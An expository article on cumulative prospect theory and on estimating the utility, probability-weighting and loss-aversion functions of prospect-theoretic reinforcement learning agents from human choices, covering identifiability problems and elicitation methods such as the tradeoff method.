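# Learning the utility and probability-distortion functions of prospect-theoretic agents from human preferences

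## What a prospect-theoretic agent is, and why its functions are usually fixed

Cumulative prospect theory (CPT) describes how people choose between options whose outcomes are uncertain. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) presented it in *Advances in Prospect Theory* as a revision of their 1979 prospect theory, intended to explain what people do rather than what they ought to do. Under the earlier standard theory, expected utility, a person gives each outcome a subjective value, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, and picks the option with the largest sum. CPT differs in two ways. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point rather than as levels of wealth. They also act as if the probabilities were different from what they are; for example, they give a one-in-twenty chance of a prize more weight than its probability warrants.

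A prospect-theoretic agent is a program that ranks its options using prospect theory. Most such agents belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to get the highest total reward on average, whereas a prospect-theoretic agent is trained to produce the distribution of total rewards that a person with particular attitudes to risk would most prefer. Two functions describe those attitudes, one for outcomes and one for probabilities. Developers have usually fixed both before training, often with numbers from the 1992 paper. The alternative is to learn the functions from people's choices.

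### From a gamble to a number

A prospect is a gamble, described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman illustrate the theory with a die. The player rolls once, receives the number shown in dollars if it is even, and pays that number if it is odd. The prospect has six outcomes (−5, −3, −1, 2, 4 and 6 dollars), each with probability 1/6, and its expected value is a gain of 50 cents.

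The reference point is the outcome level that separates gains from losses. Here it is zero, the outcome of not playing, but it can be a different level. For example, an employee who expected a $1,000 bonus may well feel a $600 bonus as a loss of $400.

The utility function u, which Kahneman and Tversky call the value function, turns a gain or loss into subjective value, with u(0) = 0. They assume that it gets flatter further from zero, so the step from $10 to $20 matters more than the step from $110 to $120, for losses as well as gains. They also assume that it is steeper for losses than for gains. Loss aversion, written λ, is the factor by which a loss outweighs an equal gain.

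The distortion function, w, is an increasing function from [0,1] to [0,1] with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. Many authors call it the probability weighting function. CPT allows one such function for gains, w⁺, and another for losses, w⁻. Both act on cumulative probabilities, and this is the part of the theory that takes some getting used to. To weigh a gain, take the chance of doing at least that well, take the chance of doing strictly better, distort each, and subtract. If the gains in a prospect are x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, then the weight on xᵢ is

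$$\pi_i = w^+(p_i + \dots + p_n) - w^+(p_{i+1} + \dots + p_n).$$

No outcome is better than the top gain, so its weight is w⁺(pₙ). The weight of a loss is the distorted probability of a loss at least as bad, minus the distorted probability of a strictly worse one. The CPT value of the prospect is the sum of πᵢu(xᵢ) over its gains and losses. In the die game, the $6 outcome gets the weight w⁺(1/6), the $4 outcome gets w⁺(1/3) − w⁺(1/6), the $5 loss gets w⁻(1/6), and so on.

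The cumulative rule uses ranks because the 1979 version of the theory, which distorted each outcome's probability separately, could rank a worse prospect above a better one. With the function that Tversky and Kahneman later fitted for gains, a 10% chance gets a weight of about 0.19 and a 5% chance about 0.13. Suppose a 10% chance of $100 is made slightly worse by paying $99 instead of $100 in half of the winning cases. Separate distortion gives the two winning outcomes weights of about 0.13 each, or 0.26 in total, and so ranks the worse prospect higher. The 1979 theory avoided this problem only by assuming that people discard plainly inferior options before they evaluate anything. Under the cumulative rule, the two weights still add up to w⁺(0.10), so the worse prospect ranks lower.

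Reinforcement learning uses the same quantity in a form that also covers continuous distributions. Write u⁺(x) for the utility of a gain (zero if x is a loss) and u⁻(x) for the size of the utility of a loss (zero if x is a gain). The CPT value of a random outcome X is then

$$\mathbb{C}(X) = \int_0^{\infty} w^+\big(P(u^+(X) > z)\big)\,dz \; - \int_0^{\infty} w^-\big(P(u^-(X) > z)\big)\,dz.$$

The integral regroups the terms of the ranked sum. The variable z runs over subjective values, and at each z the first integrand is the distorted probability of getting an outcome with a higher subjective value. In the die game, this probability is w⁺(1/2) for z between 0 and u(2), w⁺(1/3) between u(2) and u(4), w⁺(1/6) between u(4) and u(6), and zero above u(6). The area under these three steps equals the ranked sum for the gains. The formula reduces to expected utility if w leaves every probability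 unchanged, and to the plain average if u also leaves every outcome unchanged.

### The 1992 formulas and where the numbers came from

To get from the general theory to predictions, Tversky and Kahneman chose a formula for each function. For utility they took a power function in two parts:

$$u(x) = x^{\alpha} \ \text{ for } x \ge 0, \qquad u(x) = -\lambda(-x)^{\beta} \ \text{ for } x < 0.$$

For distortion they took

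$$w^+(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}},$$

and the same expression with δ in place of γ for losses. Their median estimates were α = β = 0.88, λ = 2.25, γ = 0.61 and δ = 0.69.

A 5% chance of gaining $100 has an expected value of $5. With p = 0.05 and γ = 0.61, the formula gives a distorted probability of about 0.13. The utility of $100 is 100 to the power 0.88, or about 57.5, so the CPT value is about 7.6. This value has no natural unit, so people who work with CPT usually convert it into a certainty equivalent, the sure amount that a person finds exactly as good as the prospect. Solving u(c) = 7.6 gives c of about $10, twice the expected value. A person with these parameters would therefore refuse $9 in cash and keep the prospect.

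The same calculation for high probabilities and for losses yields what Tversky and Kahneman call the fourfold pattern. Their subjects' median answers stand beside the calculated ones:

| Prospect | Expected value | Certainty equivalent from the 1992 parameters | Median certainty equivalent of the subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of gaining $100 | $5 | $10 | $14 |
| 95% chance of gaining $100 | $95 | $77 | $78 |
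| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8 | −$8 |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$83 | −$84 |

People with these functions gamble on unlikely gains but avoid risk when a gain is likely. They do the reverse with losses, paying more than the expected loss to avoid an unlikely one but gambling when a loss is likely.

Loss aversion enters once a prospect mixes gains with losses, as the die game does. The two extreme outcomes, +6 and −5, get weights of 0.24 and 0.23 instead of their probability of 0.17, and the middle outcomes get around 0.1 each. The gains contribute 1.64 to the CPT value and the losses contribute −3.08, most of which is due to λ, for a total of −1.44. A person with the median parameters therefore turns down a game that pays 50 cents on average, and would pay about 60 cents to avoid playing it.

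These estimates have long been used, but they come from a small sample. Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford and paid each a flat $25 for three one-hour sessions of hypothetical choices at a computer. The students considered 56 prospects with only gains or only losses, and eight further problems, six of which mixed the two. Tversky and Kahneman fitted the formulas to each student separately and reported the medians. They said they cared more about the qualitative pattern than about the estimates, which they gave as a compact description of their data.

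The published parameters describe even those 25 people adequately but only roughly. The table shows one miss, $10 against $14, and the mixed problems include a larger one. The students were asked how much they would need to have a chance of winning to accept a coin toss that could lose them $100. Their median answer was $202, while the parameters imply about $274.

Nor is the formula for w the only candidate. Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, proposed

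$$w(p) = \exp\left(-(-\ln p)^{\eta}\right), \quad 0 < \eta < 1,$$

and derived it from assumptions about preferences instead of picking it for convenience. The main assumption concerns prizes that require winning several times in a row. Suppose someone finds $10,000 for sure as good as a 1/2 chance of $30,000, and a 1/2 chance of $10,000 as good as a 1/6 chance of $30,000. Now square the odds, as if each win had to happen twice, and find the new smaller prize that is as good for sure as a 1/4 chance of $30,000. Prelec assumes that a 1/4 chance of that prize will then be as good as a 1/36 chance of $30,000. Together with some more technical conditions this leaves a single free number, η. The resulting curve crosses the diagonal at 1/e, about 0.37, whatever η is, so that smaller chances count for more than their probability and larger ones for less. A version with a second parameter lets the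 crossing point move.

The two formulas give similar weights over the middle of the range. With η = 0.65, a value that Prelec uses for illustration, a 5% chance gets a weight of 0.130, against 0.132 from the 1992 formula. But at one chance in a million, Prelec's formula gives 0.0040 and the 1992 formula gives 0.00022, a factor of about eighteen. Tversky and Kahneman endorsed their formula only for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, and thought that people might either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them altogether. If an agent's task includes rare disasters, it has to weight such small probabilities, and there the designer's choice of formula matters more than the 25 students' answers.

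### Policies, returns and noisy choices

Reinforcement learning adds a time dimension. In each situation, the agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves on to another situation. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In the most general case, the rule can depend on everything that has happened so far, and in the simplest case, only on the present situation. Training means searching for a good policy.

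The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, which is one complete run of the task. Because both the policy and the world can involve chance, the same policy can produce different returns on different runs, so every policy is a prospect over returns. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (Lepel and Barakat, 2024) defines the agent's goal as finding the policy whose return has the highest CPT value. The reward function scores each step of behaviour and is separate from u and w, which describe an attitude to the risk in the total return.

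The remaining ingredient is a model of noise. CPT is deterministic, in that the prospect with the higher value wins every time, whereas real people answer the same question differently on different days. The Bradley-Terry model makes the probability of preferring A to B a logistic function of the difference in their values:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v(A) - v(B))}}.$$

Two options of equal value are equally likely to be chosen, an option with an advantage of 1 is chosen 73% of the time, and one with an advantage of 2 is chosen 88% of the time. With CPT values in the formula, a person with the 1992 parameters would accept the die game, which has a value of −1.44 against 0 for declining, about 19% of the time. Researchers usually multiply the difference in values by a factor, since people vary in how consistently they choose. The value v doesn't have to come from CPT, and Lepel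 and Barakat note that some widely used methods for training language models on human feedback use the same choice model.

### How the functions came to be fixed

Prashanth, Jie and colleagues (2015) believed that their paper, *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning*, was the first to combine the two. Their running example was traffic control, where the return is a traveller's delay and the aim is to satisfy travellers, who do not judge delays by their average. To estimate the CPT value of a policy, their method simulates many returns, sorts them, and weights each one by the change in w at its rank. An outer loop then perturbs the policy at random and moves it in the direction that seems to raise the estimate. Every pass needs u and w as inputs. Prashanth and colleagues state that the two functions "will be fixed", so they drop them from the notation, and they give the 1992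 formula and Prelec's as the options for w.

Later work, such as *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation* (Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues, 2021), also started from given utility and probability-distortion functions, though it changed the goal by applying the CPT value at each step instead of once to the whole return. The paper suggests that a designer could imitate human operators of differing rationality by choosing w to suit, but it leaves open how to find the w that suits a particular operator.

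Lepel and Barakat state the assumption more explicitly than most. Their agent is given u and w, but not the reward function or a model of how the world responds to its actions; beyond u and w, it has access only to sampled runs. They say the two functions can come from domain experts, surveys, earlier studies of the target users, or behavioural research. In some applications, they note, the functions are already available or users can simply choose them. They also argue that a ready-made model suits fields like portfolio management and medical treatment, where somebody has to make trade-offs explicitly. Finally, they say a model with a few interpretable parameters is easier to explain than one that rests entirely on human feedback, and does not require collecting that feedback.

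The first of these reasons is the weakest, as Lepel and Barakat's own simulations show. In one test, the agent chooses between a sure loss of 2 and an even chance of losing 5 or nothing. With α set to 0.6 and λ to 2.5, the agent gambles, as prospect theory predicts. With the 1992 medians, it would narrowly prefer the sure loss, because the gamble would be as bad as a sure loss of 2.04. (λ makes no difference here, because both options are losses.) The example illustrates the qualitative behaviour Lepel and Barakat wanted to show, but two plausible-looking exponents in the same formula produce opposite policies. An agent meant to act on the risk attitudes of actual users therefore needs parameters from a better source than convention.

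As of February 2026, Lepel and Barakat's paper left that problem to future work. They call it a natural next step to learn or calibrate u and w from data instead of assuming they are specified, and to study how much statistical accuracy this loses and how much harder it makes optimisation. An appendix sketches two approaches, neither of which they try. One is to keep the standard formulas and estimate their parameters, which they note is already common practice outside reinforcement learning. The other is to represent u and w with neural networks trained on data jointly with the policy.

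### Three senses of "learned"

The word "learned" is used for three different problems: the two addressed in that appendix, and the case where the reward is also unknown, which neither of the appendix's approaches covers.

One approach is to choose formulas for u and w in advance and estimate only their parameters, as Tversky and Kahneman did in 1992. If u is a power function and w has Prelec's form, for example, there are only four or five numbers to estimate. This requires little data, but the estimates are only as good as the chosen formulas, and there are many to choose from. Stott (2006) combined published formulas for u, w and the noise model into 256 variants and fitted each one to experimental choices. The best variant had a power utility function, Prelec's distortion function and logistic noise. He also found that the components interact, so a formula for w that fits well with one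 utility function may fit worse with another.

Learning the shapes of the functions means allowing u and w to be any increasing curves and estimating from the data where they bend, where w crosses the diagonal, and whether u has a kink at the reference point. Tversky and Kahneman considered this approach but decided against it because, without constraints, there are too many quantities to estimate for each person. They acknowledged that when a researcher assumes a formula instead, a bad fit may mean either that CPT is wrong or only that the formula is, and it is hard to tell which from the data.

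**Learning the functions together with the reward.** Both tasks above assume that the researcher knows the value of each outcome before accounting for attitudes to risk. This is reasonable for money, since $100 is the same amount for everyone in the experiment. But a delayed journey, a course of treatment or a paragraph of text has no predefined value, so the researcher has to infer both what the person wants and how they feel about risk from the same choices.

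This last task is the hardest, and more data of the same kind will not necessarily help. Suppose someone finds a sure cup of coffee exactly as good as an even chance of dinner, where coffee has a reward of 1 and no dinner has a reward of 0. If the person takes both probabilities and rewards at face value, the reward of dinner is 2. If u is a square root and there is no probability distortion, it is 4. With the 1992 functions, it is about 2.7. All three accounts predict the same indifference, so repeating the question would not distinguish between them. In an experiment with money, the experimenter knows the size of the prize, so only u, w and noise remain to explain the choices. When the reward is also unknown, a change in it can offset a change in either function.

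## Which parts of the two functions choices can determine

With money prizes and a known reference point, choices can in principle determine both u and w, except for the unit of utility. Chateauneuf and Wakker (1999) proved in *An Axiomatization of Cumulative Prospect Theory for Decision Under Risk* that if someone's preferences follow CPT with a continuous utility function, then only one distortion function for gains and one for losses fit those preferences, and the utility function is unique up to a positive scale factor. Researchers can choose this factor freely, because doubling u doubles the CPT value of every prospect and changes no ranking.

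However, the theorem assumes ideal data. Several common kinds of experiment don't provide such data, and collecting more answers of the same kind would not fix the problem.

### Why the result holds, and what it demands

CPT multiplies utilities by weights, so it isn't obvious how choices could separate the two. The proof relies on pairs of choices in which the same weight appears twice and cancels. In Chateauneuf and Wakker's example, a person compares two gambles, each with a 1/3 chance of a large prize and a 2/3 chance of a small one. The person prefers $90 or $1 to $95 or nothing. When the small prizes rise to $9 and $8, the preference flips, and the person would rather have $95 or $8 than $90 or $9. Writing w for w⁺(1/3), the two choices imply

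$$(1-w)\,[u(1)-u(0)] \;\ge\; w\,[u(95)-u(90)] \;>\; (1-w)\,[u(9)-u(8)].$$

Dividing by 1 − w leaves u(1) − u(0) > u(9) − u(8), so the first dollar adds more utility than the ninth, whatever the distortion function is. Enough comparisons of this kind rank all differences in utility, and that ranking fixes u up to its unit, given that u(0) = 0. The tradeoff method, an experimental procedure covered in the next section, uses the same cancellation. Once u is known, w can be found from certainty equivalents. If c is the certainty equivalent of a chance p of $100, then w⁺(p) = u(c)/u(100), which does not depend on the unit of u.

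The weights cancel only if the outcome that changes keeps its rank and its sign. *An Axiomatization of Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Wakker and Tversky, 1993) illustrates this with bets on a biased coin. Suppose someone prefers $11 on heads and $20 on tails to $10 on heads and $21 on tails, but prefers $30 on heads and $21 on tails to $31 on heads and $20 on tails. Expected utility would imply that going from $10 to $11 adds more utility than going from $30 to $31. CPT doesn't imply this, because heads pays the smaller prize in the first choice and the larger prize in the second, so its weight may have changed. As long as ranks don't change, researchers can measure utility much as they would under expected utility, and *Prospect Theory* (Wakker, 2010) lists the measurement of utility among the things that expected utility and rank-dependent utility share.

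"Rich enough" is a strong condition. The theorem assumes preferences over every prospect with finitely many outcomes, at every probability, with amounts that vary continuously. It also assumes that the person never contradicts themselves and that the reference point stays fixed (whether researchers can know it is a separate problem). Wakker and Tversky, whose version of the theorem covers events without stated probabilities, also explicitly require some prospects to combine a gain the person values with a loss they want to avoid. Without such prospects, nothing would link the scale of u for gains to its scale for losses. Doubling u for losses alone would change no choice between two gain-only prospects or between two loss-only prospects, so λ could be anything.

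No actual dataset comes close to this. A finite set of questions determines w only at the cumulative probabilities that occur in it, and u only over the stakes it covers. All other values come from the chosen formula. Relying on the formula is tolerable between neighbouring points but risky at the extremes, where the 1992 formula and Prelec's differ by a factor of about eighteen.

### Gambles with a single prize

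The simplest way to study attitudes to risk is to ask for the certainty equivalent of a gamble that pays x with probability p and nothing otherwise. Such questions cannot separate u from w, however many a researcher asks. The CPT value of the gamble is w(p)u(x). Replacing u by uᶜ and w by wᶜ, for any positive c, changes this value to (w(p)u(x))ᶜ. Certainty still has a weight of 1, because w(1) = 1 and 1ᶜ = 1. Raising positive numbers to the same positive power preserves their order, so every choice among these gambles and sure amounts stays the same, as does every certainty equivalent.

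With the 1992 parameters for gains, a 50% chance gets a weight of 0.421 and $100 has a utility of 57.5. Their product is 24.2, the utility of about $37. Squaring both functions (c = 2) gives a weight of 0.177 and a utility of 3,311. Their product is 586, which is again the utility of about $37 under the new utility function, x^1.76.

The first of these two people cares less and less about each extra dollar and overweights small chances, treating 5% as 13%. The second cares more and more about each extra dollar and underweights small chances, treating 5% as less than 2%. Because of this confound, single-prize choices may not even reveal whether someone distorts probabilities. Someone with linear utility who squares probabilities makes the same single-prize choices as someone with square-root utility who takes probabilities at face value.

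A second prize breaks the tie. Consider an even chance of $100 or $25. Under the original functions its value is

$$0.421 \times 57.5 + 0.579 \times 17.0 \approx 34.0,$$

which corresponds to a certainty equivalent of about $55. Under the squared functions it is

$$0.177 \times 3311 + 0.823 \times 289 \approx 823,$$

or about $45. The power no longer passes through, since the square of a sum is not the sum of the squares, and the smaller prize now gets the weight 1 − w² instead of (1 − w)². If the alternative is a sure $50, the first person takes the gamble and the second takes the money.

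The same problem arises for losses. *Loss Aversion Under Prospect Theory* (Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and Paraschiv, 2007) gives the example of someone who finds a sure loss of €40 as bad as an even chance of losing €100. This person is risk-seeking, since the gamble loses €50 on average, and researchers in many earlier studies would have concluded that each extra euro of loss hurts less than the one before. But if w⁻(1/2) is below 0.4, the same answer implies that each extra euro hurts more.

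Mixed gambles don't necessarily help either. Suppose a subject can only accept or decline gambles with one possible gain and one possible loss. The subject accepts if w⁺u for the gain exceeds w⁻|u| for the loss, and raising both sides to the power c doesn't change which is larger. Squaring the functions raises λ from 2.25 to 5.06, but the subject accepts the same gambles. Researchers therefore cannot determine λ from these choices unless they have measured or assumed the curvature of u.

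Choosing a formula appears to solve the problem, because the computer then returns a single answer. It is worth checking where that answer comes from. The two-parameter version of Prelec's function is

$$w(p) = \exp\left(-b\,(-\ln p)^{\eta}\right),$$

which is just the one-parameter version raised to the power b. With power utility, the certainty equivalent of a chance p of x is x·exp(−(b/α)(−ln p)^η). Single-prize data can thus reveal η and the ratio b/α, but not b and α separately. The one-parameter version sets b = 1 and so yields a value for α, but only because it assumes that w crosses the diagonal at 0.37. Take someone with perfectly linear utility whose w crosses at about 0.24 (b = 1.136, η = 0.65). The one-parameter fit would report α = 0.88 for this person, and would fit perfectly.

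*Gaussian Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Motte, 2025) suggests that the exact formula for w often matters little, provided that it has the usual inverse-S shape and is flexible enough. That is reasonable if the data include gambles with several prizes, but with single-prize data, a flexible w can fit the same choices with different values of α. Researchers still disagree about when utility and distortion can be identified separately. One objection in *A Criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) Tests of Rank Dependence* (Wakker, 2023) is that an experiment claiming to refute rank-dependent weighting tried to identify the two functions in a setting where they are unidentifiable.

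### The unit of utility and the amount of noise

The logistic choice formula multiplies the difference in CPT values by a factor θ, so a larger θ means more consistent choices. The predictions depend on θ and the scale of u only through their product. The die game from the previous section has a value of −1.44, and with θ = 1 the person accepts it 19% of the time. Doubling u and halving θ changes the value to −2.88 but leaves the acceptance rate at 19%.

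Fixing the unit of utility by convention easily removes this confound. The usual convention, writing u(x) = x^0.88, sets the utility of one dollar to 1, which is easy to overlook. Switching to cents then multiplies all utilities by 57.5 and divides the fitted θ by 57.5. Comparing θ between people can also mislead. The utility of $100 is 57.5 for someone with α = 0.88 but 15.8 for someone with α = 0.6, so two people with the same θ can differ a lot in how consistently they choose.

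Noise also affects the power confound, because the logistic formula depends on the difference between two values, and squaring changes that difference even when it preserves the order. Suppose someone picks a 50% chance of $100 over a sure $30 three times out of four. The original functions and the squared ones can both reproduce this rate, each with a suitable θ. If the amounts drop to $10 and $3, the predicted rate of picking the gamble is 54% under the original functions and 50.5% under the squared ones. With enough data, a researcher could distinguish these rates and so estimate c.

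But c is then identified only by the assumption that θ is the same at all stakes. If choices depend on the ratio of the two values instead of the difference, a change in θ can fully offset a change in c, so single-prize gambles again provide no information about c. A utility curve whose shape comes from the noise model therefore deserves little trust.

### Loss aversion, weights and the unit of money

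A common test of loss aversion offers an even chance of winning G or losing L. With power utility its CPT value is

$$w^+(\tfrac12)\,G^{\alpha} \;-\; \lambda\, w^-(\tfrac12)\,L^{\beta}.$$

λ appears only in a product with w⁻(1/2), so if all the mixed gambles are even-chance ones, they reveal λw⁻(1/2)/w⁺(1/2) and not λ itself. With the 1992 medians the two weights are 0.454 and 0.421, and a researcher who ignored distortion would report a λ of 2.43 instead of 2.25. That is a small error. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2023), in *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size*, note that the two weights are close on average, but they add that individuals vary substantially.

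In their example, a person with linear utility has w⁺(1/2) = 0.5, w⁻(1/2) = 0.4 and λ = 1.25. This person is indifferent to every even bet to win or lose the same amount, just like someone with no loss aversion and no distortion. A choice between two losing options can tell them apart, because λ cancels. The first person finds an even chance of losing $100 as bad as losing $40 for sure, while the second finds it as bad as losing $50 for sure. Varying the odds in the mixed gambles is of limited help, because λ still multiplies w⁻ at every probability and theory fixes the weight only for a sure loss.

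Bleichrodt and L'Haridon avoid the problem with three linked questions from a method that Abdellaoui and others published in 2016. The numbers below are the answers a person with the 1992 parameters would give.

1. What loss makes an even chance of winning $100 or losing that amount just acceptable? About $36.
2. What sure gain is as good as an even chance of $100 or nothing? About $37.
3. What sure loss is as bad as an even chance of losing $36 or nothing? About $15.

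The first answer means that the weighted utilities of the $100 gain and the $36 loss cancel out. The answers to the other two questions give sure amounts with the same utilities as the weighted gain and the weighted loss. So u(37) = −u(−15), which contains no weights. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon used this approach with 266 students in Rotterdam, asking only hypothetical questions, and obtained loss aversion coefficients between 1.25 and 1.45, well below 2.25.

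**The unit of money** can change the value of λ without changing the person's preferences. If gains have the exponent α and losses the exponent β, a loss of x outweighs an equal gain by a factor of λx^(β−α), which depends on x unless the exponents are equal. The reported λ is this factor when x is one unit of money. For example, someone with α = 0.9, β = 0.8 and λ = 2 when amounts are in dollars has λ = 3.2 when they are in cents and λ = 1.0 when they are in thousands of dollars. For amounts above $1,024, this person's gains outweigh equal losses.

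Changing the currency unit changes nothing about the person, and all three versions predict the same choices. But when the exponents for gains and losses differ, λ means little without its unit, and copying it into a task with another unit changes the attitude to risk. Rewards in reinforcement learning often have no natural unit, so a designer who takes λ from a study with unequal exponents can't know what it implies. The 1992 medians don't have this problem because both exponents happened to be 0.88.

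### What "loss aversion" refers to

Researchers who want to measure loss aversion without assuming the formula that contains λ need another definition of it, and they haven't agreed on one. Abdellaoui and colleagues collected the definitions in use. The table shows five of them applied to the person just described, with α = 0.9, β = 0.8 and λ = 2 when money is measured in dollars.

| Definition | What it compares | Result for this person |
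|---|---|---|
| Kahneman and Tversky, 1979 | The utility of losing x with that of gaining x, for all x | 1.26 at $100 |
| Tversky and Kahneman, 1992 (implicit) | The same, at $1 only | 2.00 |
| Wakker and Tversky | The slope of u at −x with its slope at x | 1.12 at $100 |
| Köbberling and Wakker, 2005 | The slopes of u immediately on either side of zero | Infinite |
| Neilson, 2002 (weak version) | u(x)/x for every loss with u(x)/x for every gain | 0 |

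(The attributions are themselves unsettled. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon credit the 1979 paper with the condition on slopes.)

The first four definitions all give λ when the exponents are equal, which may be why their differences are easy to miss. The differences matter when fitting more flexible functions. Abdellaoui and colleagues list published estimates of loss aversion ranging from 1.43 to 4.8 and warn that they are hard to compare, partly because the studies estimated different quantities. In their own experiment, the degree of loss aversion also varied with the definition.

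Köbberling and Wakker (2005), in *An Index of Loss Aversion*, argue for an index that does not depend on the unit of payment and that separates loss aversion from both basic utility and probability weighting. The index measures the kink at the reference point, a definition that Bleichrodt and L'Haridon call the most satisfactory. However, the index depends on behaviour very near zero, where stakes are trivial and noise is large relative to any difference in value. The popular power functions also can only produce an index of zero or infinity when their exponents are unequal.

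At the other extreme, Neilson's definition compares every loss with every gain. *Neilson's Weak vs. Strong Loss Aversion* (Vaidanis and Kountouris, 2026) interprets its weak version as refusing all fair two-outcome gambles around the reference point, including lopsided ones. The paper notes that this can conflict with diminishing sensitivity, since a utility function that flattens out for large losses may make some of these gambles attractive. For example, a gamble that wins $1 with probability 1000/1001 and otherwise loses $1,000 has an expected value of zero. Without probability distortion, the 1992 utility function gives it a slightly positive value, because losing $1,000 is only about 980 times as painful as winning $1 is pleasant. With the 1992 distortion functions, the value falls to about −7, because the loss is now weighted at roughly eight times its probability. A definition based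 on u and one based on refused bets can therefore classify the same person differently. A companion paper, *Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Vaidanis and Kountouris, 2026), likewise finds that probability weighting changes how such criteria relate to each other.

Schmidt and Zank (2005), in *What is Loss Aversion?*, accept this consequence. They define loss aversion by behaviour, so under CPT it depends on the weighting functions as well as on utility. On this view, the product λw⁻(1/2)/w⁺(1/2) may be all one needs to predict responses to even-chance bets, and it is not a contaminated measurement of λ. But an agent needs λ, w⁻ and w⁺ separately to apply the same attitude to other probabilities, as it nearly always must.

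The choice of definition also affects how to interpret a finding about small stakes. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon discuss an experiment by Ert and Erev in which 78% of subjects preferred nothing to an even chance of winning or losing 100 shekels (about $30), but only 52% did when the amount was 10 shekels. Ert and Erev concluded that loss aversion disappears for small stakes. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon reply that the results may instead reflect a difference in curvature between gains and losses. Noise could also explain them. If all subjects were alike, with exponents of 0.88 and a constant λ and θ, a refusal rate of 78% at 100 shekels would imply one of 54% at 10 shekels, because the values at stake are smaller. This is close to the 52% that Ert and Erev found, and it requires no change in loss aversion under any of the definitions above.

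### Questions a dataset needs

Recovering u, w and λ requires a dataset with several kinds of question, because each kind leaves something undetermined that another can determine.

- For the curvature of u, it needs gambles with at least two non-zero prizes, in which an improvement in one prize offsets a reduction in another while the ranks stay the same. Gains and losses each need their own set.
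- For w, it needs probabilities spread over the whole range that the agent will face, again separately for gains and losses. Researchers don't have to assume a formula: van de Kuilen and Wakker (2009), in *The Midweight Method to Measure Attitudes towards Risk and Ambiguity*, build up the function from midpoints on the scale of weights.
- For λ, it needs mixed gambles together with gain-only and loss-only gambles at the same probabilities, so that the weights cancel or are known. The stakes should vary, because a single size of bet cannot distinguish a kink at zero from a difference in curvature.
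- For noise, it needs the same questions more than once and at several stakes. Repetition shows how consistent a person is, and the range of stakes shows whether one θ is enough.

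## Measuring the functions with designed questions

The uniqueness theorem implies that choices can separate u from w in principle, but an experimenter still has to find questions that do it. In the two oldest methods, the experimenter either asks for certainty equivalents or offers a sure amount and asks what chance of a larger prize would be just as good (the probability-equivalent method). Neither method separates u from w, because both assume expected utility when converting the answers into utilities. If the person distorts probabilities, the distortion ends up in the utility function.

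The error can be large. A simulated person with the 1992 functions for gains finds a 50% chance of $100 as good as a sure $37. On a scale where $100 has a utility of 1, the certainty-equivalent method therefore gives $37 a utility of 0.5, but its true utility is 0.42. A power function fitted to this one answer has an exponent of 0.70 instead of 0.88.

The probability-equivalent method does worse. The person finds a sure $50 as good as a 71% chance of $100, which implies an exponent of 0.49. For small amounts, the error goes the other way. The person finds a sure $10 as good as a 5% chance of $100, so the method assigns $10 a utility of 0.05 when the true value is 0.13. An analyst who trusted these answers would draw an S-shaped curve for someone whose true utility curve keeps getting flatter as the amount grows.

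### How the tradeoff method cancels w

*Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (Wakker and Deneffe, 1996) proposed the tradeoff method, in which people compare two gambles instead of a gamble and a sure amount, with the same probability in every question.

Suppose the probability is 1/2. The experimenter picks two small "gauge" amounts, here $10 and $50, and a starting amount of $100. The person then says what amount x₁ would make these two gambles equally good:

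- an even chance of x₁ or $10
- an even chance of $100 or $50

The second gamble pays $40 more if the coin lands one way, so x₁ has to exceed $100 by enough to make up for it. Next, the experimenter replaces $100 with x₁ and asks again, which gives x₂. Repeating this produces a chain of amounts.

Because every amount in the chain is larger than both gauge amounts, it always gets the weight w = w⁺(1/2), and the gauge amount always gets 1 − w. The first answer therefore means that

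$$w\,u(x_1) + (1-w)\,u(10) = w\,u(100) + (1-w)\,u(50),$$

or, after rearranging,

$$w\,[u(x_1)-u(100)] = (1-w)\,[u(50)-u(10)].$$

The second answer gives

$$w\,[u(x_2)-u(x_1)] = (1-w)\,[u(50)-u(10)].$$

The right-hand sides are identical, so the left-hand sides are equal. Dividing by w gives u(x₂) − u(x₁) = u(x₁) − u(100). The experimenter does not need to know w, only that it is positive and stays the same.

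The simulated person answers $167, $237, $309 and $384. The true utilities of the starting $100 and these four amounts are 57.5, 90.2, 122.8, 155.4 and 188.0, which are 32.6 apart. The experimenter sees only the dollar amounts, but can set the utility of $100 to 0 and that of $384 to 1. The three amounts in between must then have utilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. The gaps between the amounts grow from $67 to $75, so each extra dollar adds less utility.

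Someone with the same utility function who did not distort probabilities would answer $148, $198, $249 and $302. These amounts are also equally spaced in utility. Distortion changes the size of the utility steps but keeps them equal.

The gauge amounts must lie below the whole chain or above it, and the outcomes must be all gains or all losses, so that ranks and signs stay fixed. Wakker and Deneffe point out that, within those limits, the probability doesn't have to be a number. The gamble can depend on whether an operation succeeds, or be described as paying out "probably", as long as the person gives that phrase the same weight each time.

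They tested this on 54 people who imagined having one of two diseases, without knowing which, and chose between operations that would give them different numbers of years to live. The subjects had only vague information about the probabilities. The 41 people whose answers were usable gave chains that started at 6 years and continued, on average, to 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. They then answered certainty-equivalent questions over the same range. Under expected utility, their answers should have matched the three middle values of the chain, but they averaged 10.1, 15.2 and 21.4, all significantly lower. Twenty people also answered probability-equivalent questions. Under expected utility, their answers should have been 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, but they averaged 0.54, 0.70 and 0.88.

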